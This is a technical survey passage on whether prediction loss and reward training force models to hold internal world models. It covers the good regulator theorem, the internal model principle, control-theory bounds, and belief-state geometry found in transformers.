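An example shows how these work together. A coding agent reads a test log, writes itself a note, and then loses access to the log. The bug is either in the parser or in the database code, and there are four possible logs, all equally likely. The agent then receives one of three kinds of request. In the first, it must patch one of the two modules, and it earns a reward of 1 if the bug was there. The second and third also give it the option of an audit, which always finds the bug but earns only 0.75 in the second and 0.85 in the third.

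| Log | Chance that the bug is in the parser | Best choice without an audit | Best choice with an audit worth 0.75 | Best choice with an audit worth 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Parser | Parser | Parser |
| B | 0.9 | Parser | Parser | Parser |
| C | 0.8 | Parser | Parser | Audit |
| D | 0.6 | Parser | Audit | Audit |

If only the first kind of request ever comes, the agent can leave the note blank and always patch the parser. Adding the second kind forces the note to separate log D from the rest, which takes 0.81 bits on average. With all three kinds, the note has to separate C as well, and it needs 1.5 bits. It still has no reason to distinguish A from B. The smallest sufficient note therefore records exactly the posterior, while recording which log appeared would take 2 bits. In symbols,

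$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

The general proof follows the same two steps. Early observations with the same posterior lead to identical decision problems, so a memory that distinguishes them stores more than necessary. Observations with different posteriors require different decisions for at least one piece of later information, so an optimal regulator's memory must distinguish them.

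The theorem concerns what the regulator stores, which can be encoded in any form. The stored beliefs need not be a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, since the agent's note contains nothing about what a patch would do. The theorem covers such knowledge only if $S$ includes facts about how the environment responds to actions.

### Which of the four conditions hold?

**Optimal decisions.** Neither objective produces exactly optimal systems, and Wentworth's theorem has no version for small errors. A near-optimal system can lack part of the model. If the three kinds of request are equally common, an agent whose notes confuse C with A and B loses 0.05 on one episode in twelve, or about 0.004 on average. A forecaster with the same notes, asked for the probability that the bug is in the parser, would average only about 0.01 bits worse than the best possible score.

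**Information in stages.** Text arrives in order, and a fact on page 1 can matter on page 50. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does not have to decide in advance what to keep, because attention lets it look back at the earlier text. The same is true of an agent whose whole history fits in its context window. The condition does hold when a task outgrows the window and the agent continues from its own notes, because the agent must then choose what to write down before it knows what it will need.

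Another way to map training onto the theorem is to treat the training corpus as the early information and the network's weights as the memory. The corpus is no longer available when someone uses the model, so information from it does have to be stored in the weights.

**Penalized memory.** Like prediction loss, reward usually does not penalize storage. Networks and context windows have limited room, but a limit is weaker than the penalty the condition requires. In the example, a note with room for 2 bits can identify the log. The agent can then work out the posterior when the request arrives, or store a table that maps each log to an action and never compute a posterior. Large models likewise have enough room in their weights to memorize some passages word for word.

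**Many decision problems.** Wentworth's condition requires only that later information change the best decision. Pretraining can meet it even though its goal never changes, because the rest of a text can depend on almost any fact from its beginning. The condition still fails for facts that make no difference to any later text. Under the log score, the best answer to a request for the probability that the bug is in the parser is the posterior itself, so one request distinguishes posteriors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, whereas the coding agent needed two different audit prices to distinguish them.

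For outcome reward, the answer depends on the training tasks. A fixed reward for a single task may pose only one decision problem, like the first kind of request in the example, for which a blank note was enough, whereas training on varied instructions poses many. It also matters whether the agent reads the files before or after it gets its instructions. The pressure to store a general model is strongest when the agent reads first. If the user asks a question before the agent reads, the agent already knows which problem it has and needs to keep only the information relevant to it.

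The repaired theorem applies best to an agent with tightly limited memory that learns about its surroundings before it learns what people want from it. Next-token prediction, reward maximization, or a mixture of the two could produce such an agent, but neither objective guarantees the memory limit.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirements of full information and simplicity, but reaches a weaker, as-if conclusion. In its setting, an agent with an internal state acts on an environment, receives a sensor reading, and updates its state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of combined states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

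They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and always believing that its goal is met. The belief attributed to an internal state is a list, without probabilities, of the environment states that can accompany it within the regulating set.

Suppose, for example, that a thermostat controls a heater, and that each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21 degrees, switches on at 19, and otherwise stays as it was. If it starts on at 19, the temperature cycles between 19 and 21 forever. The temperature at the start of each step is 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat in its "on" state believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After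 one more step of heating, that belief implies 20 or 21, and the sensor reading shows which. If it is 21, the thermostat switches off, and its new attributed belief, "20 or 21", is consistent with the reading.

The theorem covers this thermostat even though the thermostat reads only the room's temperature. Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, and they regard its model as trivial. A detective who gradually rules out suspects is at the other extreme, with attributed beliefs that track real knowledge. The theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, and Virgo and colleagues leave that for later work.

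Language models can satisfy the premise just as trivially. A predictor that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of 15.6 bits on every token, so it keeps its loss below 16 bits forever without learning anything. An agent satisfies the premise if it succeeds from just one starting state. The proof also assumes deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say the extension to random ones is not obvious. That matters for language models, which usually sample their tokens at random.

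### How much information an action must carry

An older result from control theory avoids two weaknesses of the original theorem, since it applies to imperfect regulators and does not count a constant action as a model. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), and gave a new proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). In Conant and Ashby's notation, it is

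$$H(S) - H(Z) \le \Delta_{\text{blind}} + I(S;R).$$

The left side is the entropy that the regulator removes. $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ is the most that any blind policy, one whose actions do not depend on the state, could remove from any starting distribution. $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits that the action reveals about the state. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one bit of improvement over the blind limit.

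The proof treats a policy that uses observations as a collection of blind policies, one for each action. Over the occasions when the observing policy takes a given action, it removes no more entropy than a blind policy that always takes that action, starting from the same distribution of states. Averaging over actions gives the inequality.

Three equally likely kinds of weather have an entropy of 1.585 bits, and the perfect controller removes all of it with either heater. With the first heater, a blind controller can remove at most 1 bit. It does so, for example, if it always heats and the weather is equally likely to be mild or hot. The perfect controller's actions must therefore carry at least 0.585 bits about the weather. With the powerful heater, a blind controller can remove all the entropy, so the bound is zero.

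The bound can be loose. The first controller's actions actually carry 1.585 bits. *Proof Explained* (2025) works through a guessing game with five-bit strings, in which a correct guess resets the string to all zeros and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. A policy that sees four of the five bits reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A blind policy can remove at most 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees that the first policy uses only 1.17 bits of information, when it actually uses 4. Testing the same policy only on strings that end in 1 raises the guarantee to 3 bits. If wrong guesses scramble the string instead, the same test raises the guarantee to the full 4 bits, because blind guessing no longer helps.

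The inequality gives no useful bound for pretraining, because forecasts do not remove any entropy from the text. But a similar bound follows from prediction loss. If the next token $T$ has entropy $H(T)$ when the context is unknown, and a model's average loss is $L$, then its forecasts carry at least $H(T) - L$ bits of information about the token. For example, if the entropy is 10 bits and the loss is 3 bits, the forecasts carry at least 7 bits. This bound applies even if the model is not optimal, and calculating it does not require knowing the lowest possible loss.

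Replacing entropy with expected utility does not work for reward, because the blind limit allows any starting distribution. A blind controller could start in cold weather, always heat, and get a comfortable room every time, which no controller can beat. A more useful comparison holds the starting distribution fixed. With the first heater and each kind of weather equally likely, a blind controller makes the room comfortable at most a third of the time, so any controller with a higher success rate must be responding to the weather.

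Evaluators could apply this test to a real agent if they can work out how well a blind policy would do. Passing is evidence that the agent uses information about the state, though a lookup table could also pass. *Proof Explained* lists as an open problem whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models the environment's dynamics, not only its current state.

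## The internal model principle

The internal model principle is a family of results about dynamics from control theory. Informally, the principle is that a controller that perfectly cancels a persistent disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the version for linear systems in 1976.

### Cancelling a constant disturbance

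Suppose a room loses 2 degrees an hour to the cold outside, and let $e$ be the error, the number of degrees by which the room is below its target. A proportional controller supplies heat in proportion to the error. With a gain of 4, it warms the room by $4e$ degrees an hour, so

$$\frac{de}{dt} = 2 - 4e.$$

The room settles at an error of 0.5, where the heater exactly replaces the lost heat. A gain of 40 reduces the error to 0.05, but no finite gain removes it, because the heater would be off if the error were zero.

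Now add an integrator, a variable $z$ that accumulates the error over time. The heater supplies $4e + z$, and

$$\frac{de}{dt} = 2 - 4e - z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = 4e.$$

The integrator stops changing only when the error is zero. It then has to supply all the heat, so $z = 2$, the value of the disturbance. If the heat loss rises to 3, $z$ climbs to 3 and the error returns to zero. Åström and Hägglund (2020), in *PID Control*, give a short proof that the error always returns to zero if the system settles. If the error settled at any other value, its integral would grow forever, and the controller's output could not settle.

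The integrator is a "model" in a limited sense. A constant disturbance $w$ obeys $dw/dt = 0$, and when there is no error, $z$ obeys the same equation. The controller therefore contains the rule by which the disturbance changes, and gets the disturbance's current value from past errors. For other kinds of disturbance, the controller must contain different rules. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) explains that cancelling a sine wave of known frequency requires an oscillator of that frequency. If the heat loss grows steadily, by 1 degree per hour every hour, our integrator leaves the room 0.25 degrees too cold, because $z$ can keep rising only if some error remains.

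Bacteria have integrators too. *E. coli* adapts to any constant level of a nutrient, so it can respond to changes in the level. According to Bin and colleagues, the chemical state of a receptor serves as the integrator.

The linear result also requires regulation to survive changes in the plant, which is the system under control (here, the room and its heater). Without this requirement, a controller could reach zero error with no internal model. For example, it could measure the heat loss directly and supply exactly that much heat, plus $4e$. This works for every constant heat loss until the heater weakens to 90% of its power, after which the error settles at about 0.06 degrees. With the integrator, $z$ rises to about 2.22 and the error returns to zero. (The integrator now holds the heating command that the room needs, which is no longer equal to the heat loss.)

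The plant can also do the integrating. *Integral action*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a force that moves a mass to a target position. The mass's position integrates the force twice, so the error can reach zero even if the controller has no integrator. Attaching a spring to the mass brings the error back.

### The abstract version

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, extended the idea beyond linear systems. His later note *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) restates it using only sets and functions. Let $x$ be the joint state of the environment, plant and controller, let $\alpha(x)$ be the next joint state, and let $\gamma(x)$ be the controller's part of $x$. Let $K$ be the set of good states. There are four premises:

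1. The joint dynamics are deterministic, and from any starting point the system settles into a set $A$ of joint states, with exactly one for each state of the environment.
2. Every state in $A$ is good, so once the system has settled, it never leaves the good states.
3. While the joint state is in $K$, the controller runs on its own, meaning that its next state depends only on its current state.
4. The environment is detectable, meaning that any two different starting states in $A$ produce different sequences of controller states.

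The conclusion is that environment states and controller states match one to one once the system has settled, and that they move in step. In symbols, for $x$ and $x'$ in $A$,

$$\gamma(x) = \gamma(x') \implies x = x'.$$

To prove the match, suppose two joint states in $A$ have the same controller state. Because the controller runs on its own, its next state is also the same in both cases, and so is every state after that. Detectability then implies that the two joint states are identical.

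In the earlier example of the room with the ordinary heater, each kind of weather requires a different action. Suppose the weather now cycles through cold, mild and hot in that order. The controller is a timer that cycles through heating, off and cooling, but pauses for a step whenever the room is uncomfortable. If the timer starts out of step with the weather, it pauses at most twice and then stays in step. From then on, it needs no information from outside, and each of its positions corresponds to one kind of weather.

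If each day's weather is random instead, with the three kinds equally likely, a timer that runs on its own has a 1 in 59,049 chance of keeping the room comfortable for ten days. A controller that measures the weather every day can keep the room comfortable forever, but the principle does not apply to it because it does not run on its own.

Detectability also assumes much of what the principle seems to prove. The powerful heater that makes the room hot in any weather can stay on permanently, so its controller has only one state. This constant action counts as a model under the good regulator theorem, but Wonham's premises exclude it because the weather can't be determined from the controller's state. Wonham notes that one could drop the premise by merging environment states that the controller cannot distinguish. Here that would merge all three kinds of weather into a single state, and matching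 a single state is not evidence that the controller contains a model.

### Prediction loss

To apply the principle to pretraining, we can treat the source of the text as the environment, the predictor as the controller, and accurate prediction as the good state. Most of the premises then fail. Text is random, so the joint dynamics are not deterministic. The error never reaches zero, because even a perfect forecaster cannot remove the entropy of the text. And even when it predicts accurately, a predictor does not run on its own, because at every step it takes in a new true token that affects its next forecast.

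The premises can hold for a zero-loss predictor of a deterministic sequence. In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, and so on, a predictor that sees only the last token cannot distinguish the first 1 from the second, so it loses 1 bit on two of every three tokens. A predictor with zero loss has to distinguish all three positions in the cycle. It still reads each token, but it has already given that token a probability of 1, so reading it adds no information. If we fed this predictor its own output instead of the text, it would continue the sequence correctly forever, and its internal states would cycle in step with the source.

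Even here, the match may reveal little about the network. As a transformer with a fixed context window reads the sequence, the contents of the window repeat every three tokens, regardless of what the network computes from them.

The principle also has no version for small errors. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 0.0014 bits per token, but if it samples its output, it has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a mistake. Always choosing the most probable token would prevent these mistakes for this sequence, but not for text that is itself random. Results about belief states suit pretraining much better, because they allow both random text and a predictor that keeps receiving text as input.

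### Outcome reward

Outcome reward rarely requires perfect regulation that lasts forever. A coding agent gets its reward for fixing a bug, and then the episode ends. An agent that fails on 5% of its tasks also doesn't regulate perfectly, since it doesn't reach a good state on those tasks.

The reward-maximization tasks that come closest to meeting the principle's premises involve holding something steady against a regular disturbance, such as keeping a drone in place in a constant wind or cancelling a hum of fixed frequency. The principle requires that regulation keep working when the plant (the system being controlled) changes. Developers who train robot controllers in simulation often vary masses and friction, which resembles this requirement. The policy also needs some form of memory, because a policy that sees only the current error cannot accumulate past errors.

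Even on these tasks, high reward does not require an internal model. Suppose the reward in the heating example is $-e^2$ per hour. Once the room settles, the proportional controller with a gain of 4 gets −0.25 an hour, and the controller with the integrator gets 0. With a gain of 40 and still no integrator, the proportional controller gets −0.0025, which is 99% of the possible improvement. High gain has drawbacks in practice, such as amplifying sensor noise, so we can reasonably expect training to find integrators in some cases. But that expectation is based on engineering trade-offs that the principle does not cover.

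Noise also undermines the premise that the controller runs on its own. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider a target that allows some margin for error. To stay within that margin despite noise, a controller that corrects errors has to keep reacting even while inside it, so its next state depends on more than its current state. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that each environment state goes with exactly one joint state.

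Perfect regulation, meaning zero error, is a demanding standard even for engineers. Bin and colleagues describe it as often quite idealistic, and report a proof that no finite-dimensional controller can guarantee it for nonlinear systems under arbitrary changes to the plant. Integrators are still widely used in industry as part of PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control. Åström and Hägglund cite a survey of over 11,000 controllers in which 98% of those doing basic regulation used PID feedback. They also cite a consulting firm's finding that only half of the control loops in paper mills work well.

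### A rock that meets the criteria

Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that even if a trained system met the premises, we could not conclude that it has a model in any interesting sense. Thobani makes the same objection to the good regulator theorem.

Thobani's first example is a bicycle's suspension spring. The spring's length matches the height of the ground under the wheel one to one, but only because the ground keeps pushing on the spring. Nobody could use the spring by itself to simulate the terrain ahead. A defender of the principle could respond by requiring that the environment have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect.

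Thobani's second example meets this stronger requirement. High and low waves alternate on a beach, one each hour. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed for good. The rock is slightly radioactive, and its decay serves as a clock. The rock's position and clock together determine the current wave:

| Where the rock is | Even hours | Odd hours |
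|---|---|---|
| Beach | High wave | Low wave |
| Seabed | Low wave | High wave |

If we group the rock's states by the wave each corresponds to, the groups match the waves one to one and change in step with them. The rock therefore meets the principle's criteria for an internal model, even though it controls nothing and the waves no longer affect it.

One might object that the grouping is a trick, and Thobani agrees that the rock would be useless for prediction if the groups could be identified only by looking at the waves. If the waves simply alternate, knowing whether the hour is even is enough to identify the groups. In a complicated environment, however, identifying them would require simulating the environment, so the person doing the grouping would be supplying the model.

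Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The integrator does better than the rock by this standard because its stored value directly sets the heat. The standard also matters for interpretability, where researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some fact about the environment from a network's activations. A successful probe establishes only a match like the rock's. To show that the network uses the information, they also need to change those activations and check that its behaviour changes accordingly.

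### Beliefs that ignore observations

Baltieri and colleagues show that whenever a controller has an internal model in the control-theory sense, an observer can also interpret it as a Bayesian reasoner, which holds beliefs and updates them consistently when it gets evidence. As in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, each belief is a set of possible environment states. Suppose the weather cycles through cold and dry, mild and dry, cold and wet, then mild and wet, while a timer alternates between heating and off. When the timer is heating, the belief attributed to it is that the weather is cold and either dry or wet. One step later, the timer is off and the belief is that the weather is mild and either dry or wet.

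These beliefs change over time, but observations never affect them because the controller runs on its own. They also cannot overlap. By contrast, the beliefs attributed to the thermostat in the previous section do overlap and depend on its sensor readings. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian notion of a model is more general. It can describe systems that keep learning from what they observe, as predictors and most trained agents do.

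### Repairing the principle

A version of the principle for trained agents would have to allow randomness and controllers that respond to observations. It would also need a causal link between the environment and the model, because two things can match without affecting each other, as two accurate clocks in different cities do. The current principle covers only the states in which everything is already going well, but an agent that steers from bad states to good ones presumably needs information about the bad ones too. The principle also does not require the controller to do anything, so even a rock can qualify.

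One way to bring in the controller's actions is to infer facts about the environment from its plans. The weather example has nine joint states, because any of the three kinds of weather can occur with any of the three timer positions. Suppose we know that the timer is heating and will switch off next. The next joint state must then be one of the three in which the timer is off. If we also know that the room always stays comfortable, the weather must be cold now and mild next, so we can infer from the timer's plan and its success that mild weather follows cold. Richens and colleagues similarly extract information about the environment from an agent's choices.

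So far this is closer to a definition of an internal model than to a theorem, because the deduction follows immediately from the assumption that the controller carries out its plans. A theorem would have to establish how much we can deduce about the environment from an effective controller's plans, and for some controllers we can deduce nothing. The controller that always uses the powerful heater keeps the room hot forever, but its plan is consistent with any weather tomorrow.

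## What low prediction loss requires a model to represent

Computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, suits prediction loss much better than the control theory results do. Its main result identifies what the best possible predictor has to remember.

### Belief states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, sort histories by what they imply about the future. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ go in the same group if every continuation is equally probable after both:

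$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

They call the groups "causal states", although the definition involves only probabilities. They prove that knowing the group is enough to predict futures of any length as well as knowing the full history. Any other summary that predicts equally well must distinguish the groups, except for histories with probability zero. The groups are therefore the smallest summary that loses no predictive information, which statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic.

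Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that this holds only for predicting the whole future. A summary that has to predict only the next token can merge groups of histories that differ only in later tokens. Next-token training can still require predicting the whole future if the network reads one token at a time and carries everything forward in a single state, as a recurrent network does. If two histories leave such a network in the same state, it gives any given continuation the same probability after both. If all those forecasts are correct, the two histories have the same future. A recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must therefore be in different states after histories with different futures. Unlike Wentworth's repaired theorem, this argument needs no penalty on memory, because it allows the network to store more than necessary.

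The summary takes a concrete form when the data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability of emitting token $x$ and moving to state $j$, starting from state $i$. The belief state $\eta$ is a row of numbers, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives

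$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to $x$.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. It is the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, or a random bit that came up 0 with probability 1/6. The reader should now believe with probability 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. Continuing in this way gives seven belief states:

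| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Forecast that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forecast for the next token is 1/2 after both 01 and 10, but the beliefs differ. If the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A recurrent network that maps both histories to the same state can't do better on that later token than a forecast of 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit when the lowest possible loss is zero.

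A predictor that is slightly worse than optimal can merge 01 and 10. If it is otherwise optimal, merging them raises its loss by an average of two-thirds of a bit per text, which is less than 0.0007 bits per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. Very low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a network represents any particular distinction.

### Belief states in small transformers

The argument above covers only recurrent networks, but Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent belief states. They trained small transformers on hidden Markov models and examined the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position and that each layer adds to. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about a different hidden state.

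The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief state for each input. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting many dimensions to a chosen shape.

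In Mess3, a linear map can recover the beliefs from the next-token probabilities, so finding the beliefs in a network doesn't show that it represents more than its next forecast. To test for more, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The full information could be found only by combining all the layers. This makes sense because the last layer only has to contain the forecast.

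The experiment is good evidence that training on next tokens can produce representations of the future beyond the next token. But low loss did not require those representations to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the 36-state task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also did not test whether their networks used these representations to update their beliefs.

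### Evidence from larger models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Without further training, they prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model and let it work out the process from the prompt. They used 40 processes, 30 of them new and so unlikely to be in the pretraining data. The models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

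After that point, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. With shuffled beliefs, $R^2$ was very low. In two of the four families of processes, the activations gave more information about the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities could. Changing the part of the activations that encoded the belief, so that it encoded a different one, moved the models' forecasts towards those the new belief implied, which shows that the models use this part. It is unresolved whether they use the extra information, beyond the next-token forecast, to predict later tokens.

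The best-studied model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically only about as accurate as a predictor that uses just the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that readouts from earlier activations often predicted better than the model's own output. A probe can therefore succeed even when the model makes poor use of the information it represents.

Strings of letters are also much simpler than language. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated more ordinary text with a language model, steering its activations in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model on the text and probed it for the probability of each direction, obtaining an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41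 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognizing the current direction and only about 0.08 from using how it tends to change.

Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for real text and compare it with a model's activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches Gemma-2-9B for the simplex shapes (triangles and their higher-dimensional versions) that beliefs would form, and reports 13 candidates as preliminary evidence. A complete belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, as Shai and colleagues note, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. The evidence supports the claim that large models track beliefs about some hidden variables, but not that they have a belief state for language as a whole.

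### Attention removes the need for a summary

The theorem about recurrent networks doesn't carry over to transformers, because attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with a language of two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a transformer can use the same vector after A as after B. At the next step, it attends to the first letter and predicts the last one correctly. Its loss is 1 bit on the first letter and zero on the others, which is the lowest possible, but the vector after the first letter isn't a belief state because it doesn't determine how the text ends.

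Shai and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement for transformers, that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position. Low loss doesn't require that either. For example, a transformer can predict the texts ACCA and BCCB with identical activations in every layer at the first C, because the next letter is C in both. At the second C, attention can fetch the opening letter from the first position to predict the last letter. Only the transformer's record of all the positions together must contain the belief state, and that requirement is trivial because the text itself already meets it.

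Planning also does little to lower next-token loss. Hu and colleagues study a puzzle in which several arms extend from a central point, and a model has to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the first step requires looking ahead, since every later point has just one way onward. Transformers trained on next-token prediction learn to follow the arms but choose the first step at random. With two arms, this adds 1 bit of loss on a single token and none on the rest of the path. Once a model has learned the easy steps perfectly, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits has an even or odd sum, which gradient descent often fails to do.

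Extra training objectives can restore the pressure to summarize. Hu and colleagues train a model to predict both the token after an opening passage and the token before a later passage, and prove that a perfect model of this kind encodes a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called NextLat that takes less computation. It trains a small auxiliary network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. If this prediction and the next-token forecasts are both perfect, the hidden state must be a belief state because, as in a recurrent network, the current state and the coming tokens then determine all later forecasts.

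| Test | Next-token training | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Valid taxi routes in Manhattan between new pairs of points | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 65% | 71% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that needs planning | 33.1% | 54.8–58.7% |
| Average accuracy on language benchmarks, 1.3-billion-parameter models | 58.8% | 58.8–59.2% |

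NextLat also solved nearly all the path puzzles, and it reduced the effective number of dimensions in the taxi model's hidden states from 160 to 53. But the language models' perplexity on web text rose slightly, from 10.5 to between 10.8 and 10.9. Compact belief states and low prediction loss are therefore separate goals, and a developer can trade a little of one for some of the other. The tiny gain on language benchmarks suggests that, at this scale, compact belief states help much less with ordinary text than with puzzles.

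### Street maps, orbits and unseen transitions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Manhattan taxi rides, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. They then tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes the models generated. The models nearly always chose legal turns, but the reconstructed maps contained streets with physically impossible orientations.

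A model can choose legal turns without having low loss, so this finding doesn't prove that accurate prediction is possible without a world model, though it is often cited as proof. Suppose drivers at an intersection turn left half the time and right half the time. If a model gives "right" a probability of 0.99 and "left" 0.01, its top prediction is always legal, but its loss is 3.3 bits when the lowest possible loss is 1 bit. The taxi models may therefore have been further from the optimum than their near-perfect scores suggest.

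A bad map reconstructed from outputs also doesn't prove that the map inside the model is bad. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a taxi model accurately represents the intersections and the streets between them. The researchers established that the model uses this map to navigate by intervening on it. The model's errors may instead come from the mechanisms that locate it on the map and guide it. The taxi experiments are therefore better evidence of unreliable behaviour than of a missing map.

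Low loss requires a model to represent whatever information predicts the data, which may not be the theory a physicist would use. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. This is consistent with the belief-state theorem. For one planet orbiting one star, the shape and period of the orbit and the planet's current position are enough to predict all its future positions. A predictor needs the law of gravity only if it has to work out something it can't get from the orbit alone.

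Models trained on prediction can also fail to connect facts that imply one another. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds in which actions obey simple rules, such as "right" undoing "left". If going left from state 2 leads to state 1, then going right from state 1 must lead to state 2. They trained models on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the rest, which followed from the rules and the training data. Models trained to predict each next state fitted the training data but did no better than chance on the held-out transitions, except in a trivial world where the two actions were identical.

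Both recurrent networks and transformers failed, so attention wasn't the cause. The loss didn't cover the missing transitions. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, so that models had to combine actions internally, average accuracy rose to 96% for three types of rule, though every model still failed on a fourth. The data came from the same paths in both cases. How developers present data can therefore affect generalization even when the underlying facts are the same.

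### Effects as clues to causes

A model can lower its prediction loss by using any information that helps, including effects of the thing it is predicting. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) analyses data in which each value depends on earlier causes but has a small chance of flipping sign. An effect can appear in the text before its cause, and it then carries information about whether the cause's sign flipped.

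Suppose a value should be +1 but is recorded as −1 with probability 0.1, and an effect copies the recorded value with its own 0.1 chance of flipping. Without seeing the effect, the best forecast is the average, 0.8. A forecaster who sees the effect should forecast 0.98 if it is +1 and 0 if it is −1. This reduces the average squared error on the recorded value from 0.36 to 0.22, but increases the error relative to the original +1 from 0.04 to 0.18. Arpit proves that this pattern is general in his setting, and networks trained on such data behaved the same way. A forecaster should therefore use the effect to estimate what happened, but not to estimate what the causes alone would have produced.

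The theorem in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) doesn't support the paper's much stronger claim that the best predictors track the wrong variables and that scaling up makes this worse, even in language models. The theorem concerns an encoder that compresses a system and its environment into a single number. The encoder's score is how well this number predicts its own next value, and Liu calls an encoder "causal" if it tracks the system.

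Prediction loss scores forecasts of tokens that the model can't choose. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) shows that a constant hidden state predicts itself perfectly but forecasts tokens no better than a model that ignores the context. It also shows that if a hidden state omits any information that affects the correct next-token forecast, the token loss is above its minimum. A language model therefore can't reach the lowest loss by tracking only whatever is easiest to predict.

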